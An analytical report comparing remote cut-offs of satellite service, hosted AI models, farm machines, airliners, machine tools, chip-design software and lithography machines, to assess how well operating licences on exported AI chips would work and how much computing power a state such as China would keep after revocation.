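The replacements were slower. Yamal satellites are geostationary, staying above one point on the equator at a height of about 36,000 kilometres. When a pilot steers a drone through one, the picture and the pilot's response take almost half a second in total to arrive, during which a drone flying at 160 kilometres an hour covers about 21 metres. Starlink's satellites orbit at around 550 kilometres, so the same signals spend less than a hundredth of a second travelling to and from them.

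The worst of the disruption probably lasted days or a few weeks, depending on how fast the new terminals reached each unit. It is unclear when, or whether, the quality of communications recovered. On 23 February Kolomychenko expected slower communication, trouble coordinating mobile groups and worse drone video, but no collapse of command, because the army still had radio and fibre-optic cable. By the autumn Russia was sending jet-powered drones against Ukrainian cities, which shows that its industry had kept advancing, but not that front-line units had recovered the video links they lost in February.

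This is a mixed result for a chip authority. The cut-off worked against a hostile state that held the terminals, but the state began to replace them within a week. It could do so because the replacement satellites were already in orbit.

### The speed limits on Ukraine's drones

February's speed limit spared Ukraine's own fast drones because their terminals, according to Meduza, had access to Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments and armed forces. Ukraine gets Starshield through an agreement with the US government, according to *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again* (Ravid, 2026). It uses the service to fly reconnaissance drones, strike targets in occupied territory, and guide interceptors, which are small drones that ram incoming ones. The limit therefore grounded Russia's Starlink drones but left Ukraine's dependent on the US government's permission as well as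 SpaceX's satellites.

On the night of 13 October, without warning, Starshield terminals began losing their connection above a certain speed, which Beskrestnov put at 100 miles an hour (about 160 kilometres an hour). The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) quotes a Telegram post in which he reported disrupted missions and linked the decision to the political situation.

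Meduza reports that the limit fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres an hour the next day, low enough to affect vehicles as well as drones, and rose again a day later. The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions* dates the increase slightly earlier. Both report that the limit was back to about 160 kilometres an hour by 16 October. By then troops had cancelled combat missions, and the limit had complicated logistics and reconnaissance.

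*The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) says that a limit of 160 kilometres an hour halves the speed of some of Ukraine's most-used drones. A strike drone would need 75 minutes instead of about 38 to reach a target 200 kilometres behind the front, which gives Russian air defences twice as long to shoot it down. An interceptor limited to that speed can't catch a jet-powered drone.

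#### Who gave the order

*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) cites two US officials and a Western official who said the Defense Department's leaders had received a message from inside the White House to slow the service. A senior US official replied that the president had never made such a request. The White House did not answer questions about whether anyone else there had. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield and decides on any limits. *Musk pushed Trump to slow Starlink in Ukraine* (Murdoch, 2026) relays a different account from the Telegraph, in which Musk had urged Trump to impose the limits.

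The dispute behind the order is better documented. The United States wanted Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. Trump blamed the attacks for high energy prices before the November midterm elections, and American envoys had repeated the demand at a tense meeting in Miami on 9 October.

Trump later announced that all the restrictions were gone. On 23 October Serhiy Sternenko, a former adviser to the defence ministry, reported that the service was still unstable (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Starlink and Starshield remain unstable in Ukraine despite Trump's claim*, 2026). The next day the ministry's monitoring systems recorded stable connections above 400 kilometres an hour, one of the few actual measurements in the affair. The new minister, Evgeniy Khmara, credited direct dialogue and President Zelensky's persistence, and mentioned no concession on refineries (*Ukraine's Ministry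 of Defence records the restoration of Starlink/Starshield speed*, 2026).

#### The limits return

The restoration lasted less than three weeks. On 12 November Zelensky announced that the limit had been back for several days along the entire front and over occupied territory, Reuters reported in *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences* (2026). A Ukrainian official told Ravid that the restrictions had affected 10% of missions on the first day and 50% on the second, and that every mission was failing by the third. These round figures come from one anonymous official, who gave no count of missions, and they presumably apply only to missions that need the higher speed.

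SpaceX called the reports false and denied any change to Ukraine's access (Cook, 2026, *Europe and US on collision course over Starshield*). Zelensky said the company had blamed any connection problems on a technical issue, but he did not believe that explanation.

By late November the limit seems to have narrowed to cover only land Russia occupies, according to a senior member of the Ukrainian military cited in *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026). Another military source said that drone losses were extremely high on some strike missions and that others were cancelled, again without giving figures. The affected drones included the FP-2, which can carry 200 kilograms and has a range of 700 kilometres.

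The limit was still causing problems on 2 December. *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reports Musk's position that he had restricted only Starlink, and Zelensky's complaint that interceptors still couldn't catch jet-powered drones over occupied land. A senior NATO official called the situation "ambiguous and confusing" (The New Voice of Ukraine, *NATO confused about what is going on with Starshield in Ukraine*, 2026). Starlink and Starshield had lost different functions at different times and in different regions, and NATO could not work out who was making the decisions.

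A partial cut-off can keep a user dependent in a way that a total one does not. Seven weeks after the first limit, Ukraine had not replaced Starshield. Meduza had urged Ukraine's commanders in October to look for an alternative, but in November Cook saw no real one. Russia had started to switch in four days, but it had its own satellites and had lost the service completely. Ukraine still had most of its service, including the ordinary communications its army relies on, so an abrupt move to something slower would have hurt it more than the speed limit did.

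### The June order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic runs its Claude models on servers it controls. Users send text and get text back, but never receive the weights. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then its most capable models. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, writes that Washington had never before used export controls to withdraw an AI model already in service.

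Someone had reportedly found a jailbreak for Fable, a way around the model's safeguards, and officials saw it as a serious cybersecurity risk. Anthropic considered the flaw narrow and fixable.

The order covered every foreign national, including those at institutions in allied countries, and named no country or organisation. Chavez contrasts this with the American sanctions on Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who reportedly lost access to a Microsoft email account. That case involved one known person. To block only foreign nationals, Anthropic would have had to sort all its users by nationality, which an online account seldom reveals. A single business account may also serve employees from a dozen countries. The company complied by disabling both models for everyone, including Americans.

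The government had reversed the order by 9 July, when Chavez wrote, so the cut-off lasted less than six weeks. During it, leaders of some G7 countries reportedly discussed a trusted-partner channel to restore access for vetted allies and companies, and EU officials later made a similar request. They wanted the service back more than revenge or immediate independence from it, although the episode also strengthened the European case for independence.

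Restoring service was technically easy once the order ended, because the models had never left Anthropic's servers and users had nothing to repair or reinstall. During the cutoff, foreign users kept what the models had already produced for them, such as finished code, but could not use the models to produce more.

### Where a chip differs from a service

A chip in a state's own data centre needs nothing like SpaceX's satellites or Anthropic's servers, but an operating licence makes it behave like a service as long as the lock holds:

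| | Starlink terminal | Hosted AI model | Chip without a lock | Chip that needs operating licences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the user holds | Antenna and modem | An account and past outputs | Everything needed to compute | Everything needed to compute, and a lock |
| What stays with the provider or authority | Satellites and network | The model and the chips it runs on | Nothing the chip needs | The signing key |
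| What happens when contact ends | The connection drops at once | Access ends at once | The chip keeps running | The chip runs until its licences are used up |
| What the user gains by defeating the device's security | Perhaps a false identity, which SpaceX can block | Nothing, as there is no device to defeat | Nothing, as there is no lock | Full use of the chip without the authority |

The February operation shows that licences could give an authority much of the control over chips that a provider has over its service. Suppose a country has 100,000 licensed chips and smugglers have taken 10,000 of them to a hostile state. The authority asks every owner to register, much as Ukraine did, and then renews licences only for registered chips. It needs no access to the hostile state's territory and no list of the smuggled chips, because any unregistered chip loses its licence by default. The smugglers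 might pay a front company to register their chips, as Russians tried to do with Ukrainian citizens. If an honest owner's chips were cut off, the authority could restore them by sending new licences.

Licensing would allow a more selective cutoff than Anthropic could manage in June, since each licence covers one chip and the authority can refuse to license one state's chips without affecting anyone else's. But it could not enforce an order based on nationality either, because a chip cannot identify who is using it.

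Some of SpaceX's powers have no equivalent in a basic operating licence. SpaceX has to know roughly where a terminal is in order to serve it, so it can apply different rules in Kyiv and occupied Donetsk, and can tell how fast the terminal is moving. An isolated chip gives the authority no such information, and its licence limits how much it computes regardless of what the work is or where the state has moved the chip. To copy the selective limits of October, the authority would need a separate way to verify location or a processor that inspects the work itself.

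Withholding a chip's licences would also take effect more slowly than restricting Starlink did. Ukraine's drones lost speed overnight, and the speed threshold changed twice more within about two days. Ukrainian commanders learned of each change when their drones disconnected. A chip would keep working until it used up its reserve of licences, which would give its holder time to plan.

A state whose next licence failed to arrive would know which office should have signed it but might not know why it hadn't, because the office could blame a technical fault, as SpaceX reportedly did. If several governments had to sign, the state might have as much trouble as NATO did finding out which of them had refused.

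The largest difference, shown in the table's last row, is that Russia could not recover Starlink by studying terminals, because the missing part was in orbit, whereas a state whose chips have halted has every part it needs in the building. The Starlink cases are therefore no evidence that a chip's lock would hold. They are better evidence about what happens after a successful cut-off, when the state looks for substitutes, though Russia's task was easier. It could send existing satellite terminals to the front by lorry within days, while a state that has lost 100,000 AI chips needs other chips and may have few in store.

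Providers can also keep more of a service near the customer. Chavez describes a Google cloud that can run fully air-gapped, and a commitment by Microsoft to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if Microsoft had to stop serving them. An American order could still affect customers under either arrangement, because they would still want updates and support. But a customer running the software in its own building is more like the owner of a chip than the owner of a Starlink terminal, and would have some time to adapt before the loss of updates caused problems.

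## What happened to exported equipment when its makers disabled it or withdrew support

Tractors, airliners and machine tools are a closer comparison to AI chips than satellite services are, because whoever holds them has the whole working device. Foreign makers have tried to make such equipment unusable by locking it or refusing to maintain it. Most of the cases come from Russia, which kept a great deal of Western equipment after the makers stopped dealing with the country in 2022.

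### Farm machines locked from a distance

In spring 2022 Russian soldiers emptied a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, an occupied city in southern Ukraine, and sent the machines about 1,100 kilometres to Chechnya. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, by CNN's Fylyppov and Lister, reports that the thieves then found they could not use the machines because somebody had locked them remotely. DW puts the total at 27 vehicles worth nearly $5 million, including combine harvesters at $300,000 each. According to the Washington Times (2022), the dealership itself shut the machines down, and they stood idle at a farm near Grozny.

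DW and The Washington Times both repeated a CNN report that relied on an unnamed source in Melitopol. The story is plausible, since GPS showed where the machines had gone. But it covers only the first weeks after the theft, so it does not show how long the lock held. Whoever had the machines could also strip them for parts.

The lock in Melitopol worked because a command reached the harvesters. If the thieves had removed the antennas before the dealer noticed the theft, they might have kept working machines. A state that expected its AI chips to be disabled would keep them offline from the start. The lock also had to defeat only soldiers and whoever they could hire, not a national laboratory.

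### Russia's Western airliners

Russia's airlines depended on foreign aircraft at least as heavily as a country without its own chip industry depends on foreign chips. According to the Kennan Institute, more than 80% of the aircraft at Russia's twenty largest airlines were foreign-made in February 2022. Philip (2023) reports in *Russian airlines continue operating Western-made fleet by moving components from old aircrafts* that foreign leasing companies owned more than two-fifths of the Western jets and immediately demanded them back. Boeing and Airbus stopped their technical support, and Western governments banned the sale of parts, but the jets' engines could still be started without authorization from their makers or owners.

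Russia quickly overcame the legal obstacles. An airliner needs an airworthiness certificate, which is a national regulator's confirmation that the plane is fit to fly. Fortune (2022) reports that Russia issued its own certificates for the foreign-owned planes, and that its airlines cancelled international flights so that the leasing companies that owned the planes could not seize them at foreign airports. By the end of September 2022, Russian airlines were resuming flights to Sri Lanka, Egypt and Thailand, though they may have chosen planes that nobody else could claim. The leasing companies had largely written off their aircraft.

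This closely resembles revoking a chip through its counterparties. Some countries' courts would still enforce the aircraft owners' rights, so Russia lost routes to those countries, but those rights had no effect on domestic flights, such as those from Moscow to Vladivostok.

#### Wear and cannibalization

Russia had more trouble replacing parts than certificates. The consultants Stewart, Sargent and Franzoni report in *Ukraine Sanctions Stifle Russia’s Commercial Aviation* that the country's in-service commercial fleet shrank by 17% in 2022. Some of that fall was probably due to the loss of foreign routes rather than a shortage of parts. Philip reports that by March 2023 the airlines were keeping planes flying with components from old aircraft and from friendly countries.

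Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023) counted 817 foreign-made planes in the passenger fleet in April 2022. By September 2023 at least 72 of them had malfunctioned after unauthorised companies repaired them with parts of unknown origin. Planes also malfunction after proper repairs, so sanctions can't explain all 72. The rise in foreign planes' share of incidents in Russia is better evidence of their effect. That share had never exceeded 40%, but it was around 60% in the first eight months of 2023.

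According to the Odessa Journal, the airlines' Western-made planes also missed two kinds of heavy maintenance inspection, one due every 18 to 24 months and a deeper one due every 6 to 12 years. The Journal quotes Dmitry Yadrov, the head of Russia's aviation regulator, as saying that airlines retired 58 aircraft in 2024 and had 1,138 left. That is a loss of about 5% at most. At that rate, Russia would still have about half its planes after 14 years.

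Keeping the rest in service has become expensive. Espreso (2025) reported in October 2025 that Aeroflot was to receive eight Boeings from the cargo airline Volga-Dnepr solely for parts. The deal was worth about $130 million, or $16 million per plane. Ukraine's military intelligence has since reported that Russia is dismantling even new aircraft for parts, according to Euromaidan Press.

The decline seems to have sped up in 2026. Jetsetter Guide's *Sanctions Ground Fifth of Russian Aviation Fleet*, a travel site's summary of reporting by The Moscow Times, says the charter airline Azur Air was flying only 6 of its 23 aircraft after the regulator ordered inspections over serious engine problems. These figures are second-hand. A fifth of the fleet on the ground is still far less than Ukraine's foreign intelligence service forecast in October 2025, when it said the fleet might shrink by more than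 half by 2026.

Yadrov's worst case is that Russia will retire 339 aircraft by 2030. According to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, only about 109 of these are foreign planes that Russia cannot fully service, and the other 230 are Soviet planes 40 to 60 years old. Manufacturers delivered one of the 15 airliners planned for 2025, so the airlines have hardly begun to replace either group. Ukraine's military intelligence estimates that Western planes still carry about 95% of Russia's passengers.

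#### What a similar decline would mean for chips

A chip without a lock is in much the same position as these airliners, but its owner is probably better off. A chip has no moving parts, and a failed chip endangers nobody and technicians can replace it.

If a state lost 5% of its chips a year, it would still have about 86% of them after three years, the working life that O'Gara and colleagues assume for AI chips. In that time, the world's computing power would grow about twelvefold if it kept doubling every ten months. The state would fall behind mainly because it could not buy new chips, and much less because its old ones had lost support.

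### Machine tools that lock when somebody moves them

A computer numerical control (CNC) machine tool cuts metal parts automatically from a digital design, with errors of a few thousandths of a millimetre. Arms factories use these machines to make engines, guidance systems and ammunition. Before the war, Russia imported 70 to 90% of its CNC machine tools, according to StateWatch's *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025). Because the machines can also make parts for nuclear weapons, some Japanese manufacturers fit them with a lock.

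The lock includes a sensor that detects when somebody moves the machine. According to a warning label in the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024), the machine will not run after a relocation or a vibration above a set limit. Vernyi explains in *Machine Tools as WMDs* that the owner must then get a new password from the manufacturer. Marubeni Citizen-Cincom began fitting these sensors to machines for Asian countries in 2001 and made them standard on all its new machines in April 2007.

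The Japanese government gave buyers and sellers reasons to accept the lock. METI's *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）１に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について* (2009), a notice from the economy ministry, dropped the requirement that buyers get the exporter's consent before moving a machine with a detector within the same country, as long as the machine did not change hands. In March 2014 the ministry required detectors on controlled machines exported to certain regions as stock, before they had a final buyer. CISTEC's *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて* (2015), a letter from a Japanese export-control centre, called this reasonable for China and India but asked the ministry to exempt seven other Asian markets.

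Of the equipment in these cases, a machine tool with a relocation lock most resembles an AI chip that needs operating licences. Both stop without an outside command and restart only with new permission. But the machine tool needs permission only after it is moved, whereas the chip's licence expires wherever the chip is. StateWatch reports that over 80% of the Western machine tools that Ukrainian intelligence has identified in Russian arms plants probably arrived before the 2022 invasion. A relocation lock would not stop a machine that went straight from its manufacturer to an arms plant in 2015 unless someone moved it.

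The lock seems to stop some machines that are moved without authorisation. *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* (2021), by the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association and CISTEC, asked the ministry not to treat an unauthorised move as a breach of the buyer's pledge if the lock had left the machine unable to cut. Exporters would prove this with photographs of the machine and its display. The industry probably made the request because it had such cases or expected them. Many may have involved ordinary companies that moved a workshop without reading the label.

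#### Foreign machine tools in Russian arms plants

There seems to be no public count of how many machines in Russian arms plants have relocation locks, or how many the locks have stopped. One episode suggests that the locks don't stop every machine moved to Russia. In August 2025 The Kyiv Independent reported that more than 300 machine tools from the Japanese company Tsugami had gone missing after being sold to seven Chinese firms. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner had traced about 30 of them to Russia. Nobody could disable them remotely, so Japan ordered Tsugami to stop supporting machines operating in Russia. Any of these machines that do operate there either had no relocation lock or had one that somebody got past.

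DMG Mori, a German-Japanese company that made more of the machines in StateWatch's count than any other, says it is fitting more of its products with devices to guard against unauthorised relocation (DMG Mori 2024). It also had a factory in the Russian city of Ulyanovsk. An internal investigation in 2023 found that its remaining employees in Russia had sold 122 Russian-made machines without management's knowledge. The Russian state took control of the factory in February 2024, and StateWatch reports that the factory has since resumed production for the arms industry.

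Withdrawing support has not removed foreign machine tools from Russia's arms plants either. By 29 April 2026, Ukraine's public database listed 1,635 of them in 218 plants, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ukrainian Govt exposes foreign technology fuelling Russia's war*. Six months earlier, StateWatch had reported nearly 1,400 Western machines in about 160 plants. The number may have risen only because Ukrainian analysts identified more machines, and the later count includes machines from Chinese makers.

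Russian factories have kept their Western machines running with help from inside and outside the country. *Investigation* (Yurchenko, 2026) describes leaked documents showing that Galika-Service maintains Western machinery used by more than 50 Russian defence companies and helps arms factories obtain Western-made parts. *Siemens and Fanuc Left Russia* (Steblivskyi and Liemienov) reports that new machines arrive from Chinese and Taiwanese factories with control systems from Germany's Siemens or Japan's Fanuc already installed. It also reports that companies belonging to Almaz-Antey, which makes Russia's air defence systems, are developing spare parts for Western machines and planning to replace the machines' control systems.

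The factories are reluctant to switch. One customer told a Russian distributor that it had chosen Fanuc because more specialists know the system. In Euromaidan Press' *Istories* (2024), the analyst Kamil Galeev predicts that Russia could last "quite a long time" on Chinese machines, and that the critical moment would come if suppliers targeted the software. More than two years later, Russian arms plants still use Western control systems.

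A factory that replaces a machine's control system would probably remove the relocation lock too, since the lock seems to work through that system. The factory could then use the new controller with the original motors, spindle and frame. A state can't remove the lock this way from an AI chip if the lock is part of the same silicon as the computing circuits.

### Chip-design software withheld from China

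Engineers design chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which lays out and checks circuits that may contain billions of transistors. The three leading suppliers are Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and the EDA business of Siemens. In late May 2025 the US Commerce Department ordered all three to stop exporting to China (TechNode, 2025). Cadence disclosed that it would need an export licence even for transfers within China, according to Wccftech's *Trump Administration Removes Chip Design Software Restrictions On China*.

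Synopsys received its letter on 29 May (Synopsys, 2025) and suspended sales and access to its technology, according to Caixin Global (2025). The department withdrew the order on 2 July, and Synopsys announced that day that it was working to restore access (Synopsys, 2025). By 3 July, Siemens had restored "full access" and resumed sales and support, according to Hemmelgarn (2025).

Customers usually license this software for a fixed term, and it stops working at the end of it unless they renew. Programs already installed in China therefore probably kept running, but customers could not buy new licences or get technical help. It is unclear from Hemmelgarn's phrase whether some installed programs had also stopped.

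Siemens had received a letter dated 23 May, so its restrictions lasted about 40 days. If every customer had a one-year licence and renewal dates were spread evenly, about 11% of licences would have expired in that time, or under 4% with three-year licences. An authority that issued weekly operating licences for chips would have stopped all the chips well within 40 days, except any with a large reserve.

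TechNode suggests that the reversal may have come from trade talks in June, when the United States reportedly agreed to ease several technology restrictions. Trivium China (2025) had read the ban as a negotiating tactic from the start, because keeping it in place would have been disproportionately disruptive. The episode is therefore almost no evidence about how China would have coped with expired licences, but it is better evidence about the authority, which gave up its leverage before most licences could have expired. Chips with short licences would put pressure on the other side sooner, but the authority would also face the political consequences of the disruption sooner.

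### Chipmaking machines in Taiwan

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. Its largest customers include Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's leading AI chips. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) cites people familiar with the matter who said both companies could disable the machines if China invaded Taiwan. US officials had privately raised the danger with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, and ASML reassured the Dutch government that it could shut the machines down remotely. The Netherlands has also run simulations, according to the Bangkok Post's version of the story.

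The sources were anonymous, and ASML had a strong incentive to sound confident, since it might have lost export licences if it had expressed doubt. No outsider has seen the switch work. If it depends on a command from the Netherlands, an invader could defeat it by cutting the cables before the command arrives, although TSMC's staff might still disable machines by hand.

An occupier would have trouble even if every kill switch failed, because these machines need regular servicing with parts and software that only ASML can supply. The occupier could probably run them for a while, then strip some for parts to keep others going, as Russia does with its airliners. Output would probably fall faster than Russia's fleet has shrunk, because a plane can fly safely with many small faults, whereas a slight misalignment in a lithography machine can ruin every chip it prints. Any estimate of how many weeks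 or months the decline would take is a guess.

A finished AI chip doesn't need this kind of care, so losing a maker's engineers is a serious threat to a state that wants to produce advanced chips but a minor one to a state that only wants to run the chips it already has.

### Four questions about each case

Answers to the same four questions show how differently these cases bear on AI chips:

| Equipment | Did it need fresh authorization? | Could the holder replace the supplier? | How long until a workaround? | How much performance was lost? |
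| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farm machines from Melitopol | Yes, once the dealer had locked them | Not for unlocking, as far as anyone reported | Nobody reported one in the first weeks | All of it, by a single account |
| Western airliners in Russia | No, apart from certificates that Russia could issue itself | Partly, with parts from old planes and friendly countries | Under seven months for certificates, about a year for parts | 17% of the working fleet in 2022, and perhaps a fifth grounded in 2026 |
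| Machine tools with relocation locks | Only after a move or a strong vibration | Perhaps, by fitting another control system | Unknown | All of it until the owner gets a password |
| Machine tools without such locks in Russia | No | Largely, with local servicing and machines from China | Factories kept them running throughout | Unmeasured, but small enough for arms production to continue |
| Chip-design software in China | Yes, when a licence ended | Probably not quickly for advanced designs | The United States lifted the order after about 40 days | Probably little in that time |
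| ASML's machines in Taiwan | Not as far as is public, but ASML can reportedly shut them down | No | Untested | Untested |

For more than four years, Russia kept using most of the equipment that needed no new authorization. This is fairly strong evidence about chips already in data centres, because the makers withdrew support broadly and intended to cause harm, and Russia still managed without it.

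There is much less evidence for locks. Farm machines and relocated machine tools reportedly stopped working, but the people holding them were thieves or ordinary businesses, with at most a few million dollars at stake. A state with 100,000 locked chips would have a stronger reason to break the locks, and much better engineers. None of these cases involved a state with years to break a lock that needs regular renewal.

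Russia's workarounds also depended on what it could get elsewhere. It had old planes to strip for parts, Chinese factories to order from and repair companies that already knew the machines. When it lost Starlink, it had other satellites in orbit. A state holding AI chips with a working lock can't strip one halted chip to repair another, because each needs the same kind of licence to run.

### Cases that never became public

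Some locks probably work without anyone hearing about it. Vernyi suspected that other manufacturers might fit relocation detectors without publicising them, and a machine that stops in a small workshop abroad does not make the news. The 2021 letter mentions stopped machines only because exporters wanted the rules changed. The Melitopol story came out because somebody who knew about the theft talked to a journalist.

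A state that breaks a lock has stronger reasons to keep quiet, because a manufacturer that found out could fix the flaw in its next model and stop selling to the state's front companies. A harvester that won't start is also easier to notice than a machine tool running without its maker's password, which looks from the outside like any other working machine. The public cases therefore probably make locks look more reliable than they are.

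The figures for Russia are also slanted. Many come from Ukrainian intelligence, which wants allies to believe both that sanctions are wearing Russia down and that too much equipment still gets through. Yadrov, the official who gave the airliner counts, may want to reassure passengers or obtain more money for new planes. The retirements and the purchases of planes for scrap are harder to distort than the forecasts, and they suggest a slow decline.

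## How much AI capability a state keeps after losing its imported chips

A state whose AI chips halted for lack of an operating licence would lose the use of those chips as well as its suppliers, whereas Russia's airlines lost their suppliers but kept their planes. The state would have to rely on domestic chips, older imports without a lock, and models it had already trained, none of which the licensing authority could stop. China is in a fairly strong position because it makes its own chips as well as buying, smuggling and renting foreign ones. A Gulf state that imports nearly all its chips is in a much weaker position.

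### China's stock of chips

Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. The unit leaves out memory and software, so it only roughly measures what a chip can do in practice.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds up four sources of supply, mostly to the end of 2025:

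| Source | Estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' filings and sales data |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Simulation based on a CNAS estimate for 2024 and later reports |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports and rated performance |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Simulation based on known data centres, with an allowance for unknown ones |

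The total is about 2.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* reached the same figure by estimating how much computing China's AI workloads need. Its author admits this involved a lot of guessing, so the match is partly luck.

The chips inside China come to about 1.8 million H100e. The research group Epoch AI separately estimated from customs records and production data that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had gone to China, including China's own chips, and 72% to the United States. Its *Geopolitics of AI* summarises the estimate. ChinaTalk puts the world total at 20 million H100e, and 10% of that would be 2 million.

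#### How many chips smugglers brought in

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers diverted 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates. The first, about 530,000 H100e, starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that smugglers diverted nearly 300,000. Epoch AI discounted these allegations for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled them up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade. The second, about 700,000 H100e, multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each probably sells.

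Trade records partly confirm that the flow of smuggled chips was large. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $2.5 billion of servers in the largest smuggling indictment held about 141,000 H100e. If the $3.2 billion difference in the trade records bought a similar mix of servers, about 180,000 H100e reached China through Malaysia alone.

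*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer, higher estimate. Based on a commercial model that tracks where AI chips go, it concludes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips ended up in China. For comparison, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts and 1.7 million H100e in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts is about 1.3 million H100e. This is within Epoch AI's range but twice its central estimate, though the newer estimate also covers most of 2026.

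At the end of 2025, imported chips provided about half of the computing power inside China. The share is 50% using ChinaTalk's figures and 55% using Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling.

### What China can make for itself

Huawei made more than three-quarters of the Chinese chips in ChinaTalk's count. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) estimates that the company produced 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e. NVIDIA's output for 2026 is about 23 million H100e.

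Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Half of its 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory instead, and another 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The remaining 510,000 depend on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled before American controls took effect in December 2024, or have smuggled in since. Most of these 510,000 chips are a faster model, so they supply roughly two-fifths of the total computing power of Huawei's 2026 chips.

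Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, that could rise to 12 to 18 million in 2030, still less than NVIDIA makes now.

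Manufacturing is the other limit. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC, the company that makes Huawei's processors, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Huawei partly makes up for this by linking more chips together. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a working data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100e. All of that capacity comes from Huawei chips, so a revocation would not affect it.

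These figures suggest how quickly domestic supply could replace lost imports. China had about 904,000 H100e of its own chips at the end of 2025, and Huawei's 2026 output roughly doubles that to 1.78 million. At the same rate of production, doubling it again would take two years. If Huawei lost its supply of foreign memory and nothing else changed, it would make only about 500,000 H100e a year, and that second doubling would take more than three and a half years. Growing Chinese HBM production should shorten that time.

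The imported share has probably fallen by the end of 2026, unless smuggling has kept pace with Huawei's production. With no further imports during the year, imported chips would make up about 39% of a stock of 2.9 million H100e. With the higher smuggling figure from Patel and colleagues, they would still make up about 50% of roughly 3.5 million H100e.

### A model of loss and recovery

A simple formula gives the share of its computing power that a state loses:

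*L* = *s* × *r* × (1 − *u*)

Here *s* is the imported share of the state's computing power, *r* the share of those imports that the authority can revoke, and *u* the share of the revocable chips that the state unlocks.

After the revocation, the state has 1 − *L* of its old computing power. If other supplies double this remaining stock every *T* months, it grows to (1 − *L*) × 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup> after *t* months. It is back at the old level when

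*t* = *T* × log<sub>2</sub>(1/(1 − *L*))

Suppose 60% of a state's computing power is imported and the remaining stock doubles every 12 months. If the authority can revoke half the imports and the state unlocks a fifth of the revoked chips, the state loses 24% of its computing power and recovers in about 5 months. If the authority can revoke all the imports and the state unlocks none, the state loses 60% and needs about 16 months to recover.

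#### The model with China's figures

China's imported share is about 50%. The doubling time was about 12 months for its stock of domestic chips at the end of 2025, and is about 24 months for the larger stock at the end of 2026. The values of *r* and *u* below are assumptions, except in the first row:

| Case | Loss | Recovery if *T* = 12 | Recovery if *T* = 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No import has a lock (*r* = 0) | 0% | None needed | None needed |
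| Half have locks, and China unlocks half of those | 12.5% | 2 months | 5 months |
| Half have locks, and China unlocks none | 25% | 5 months | 10 months |
| All have locks, and China unlocks a fifth | 40% | 9 months | 18 months |
| All have locks, and China unlocks none | 50% | 12 months | 24 months |

The first row describes the present, because none of China's imported chips needs an operating licence.

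The formula underestimates how long China would take to recover from small losses. It assumes that the remaining stock will double in the same time whatever its size, but factory output doesn't depend on how many chips China has left. With steady output of 880,000 H100e a year, China would need about 12 months to replace a 25% loss, compared with 10 under the formula.

Smuggling could speed up the recovery. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in about 480,000 H100e during 2025. If they continued at that rate with chips that had no locks, the doubling time would fall from 24 months to about 16. If every new chip needed a licence to run, smuggled chips would soon stop working too.

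#### What happens if China buys locked chips

By early March 2026 NVIDIA had made about 250,000 H200 chips for Chinese customers and was waiting for Beijing to approve the imports, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100. If China added 250,000 locked H200s to a stock of 3 million H100 equivalents, revoking them all would remove about 8% of its computing power.

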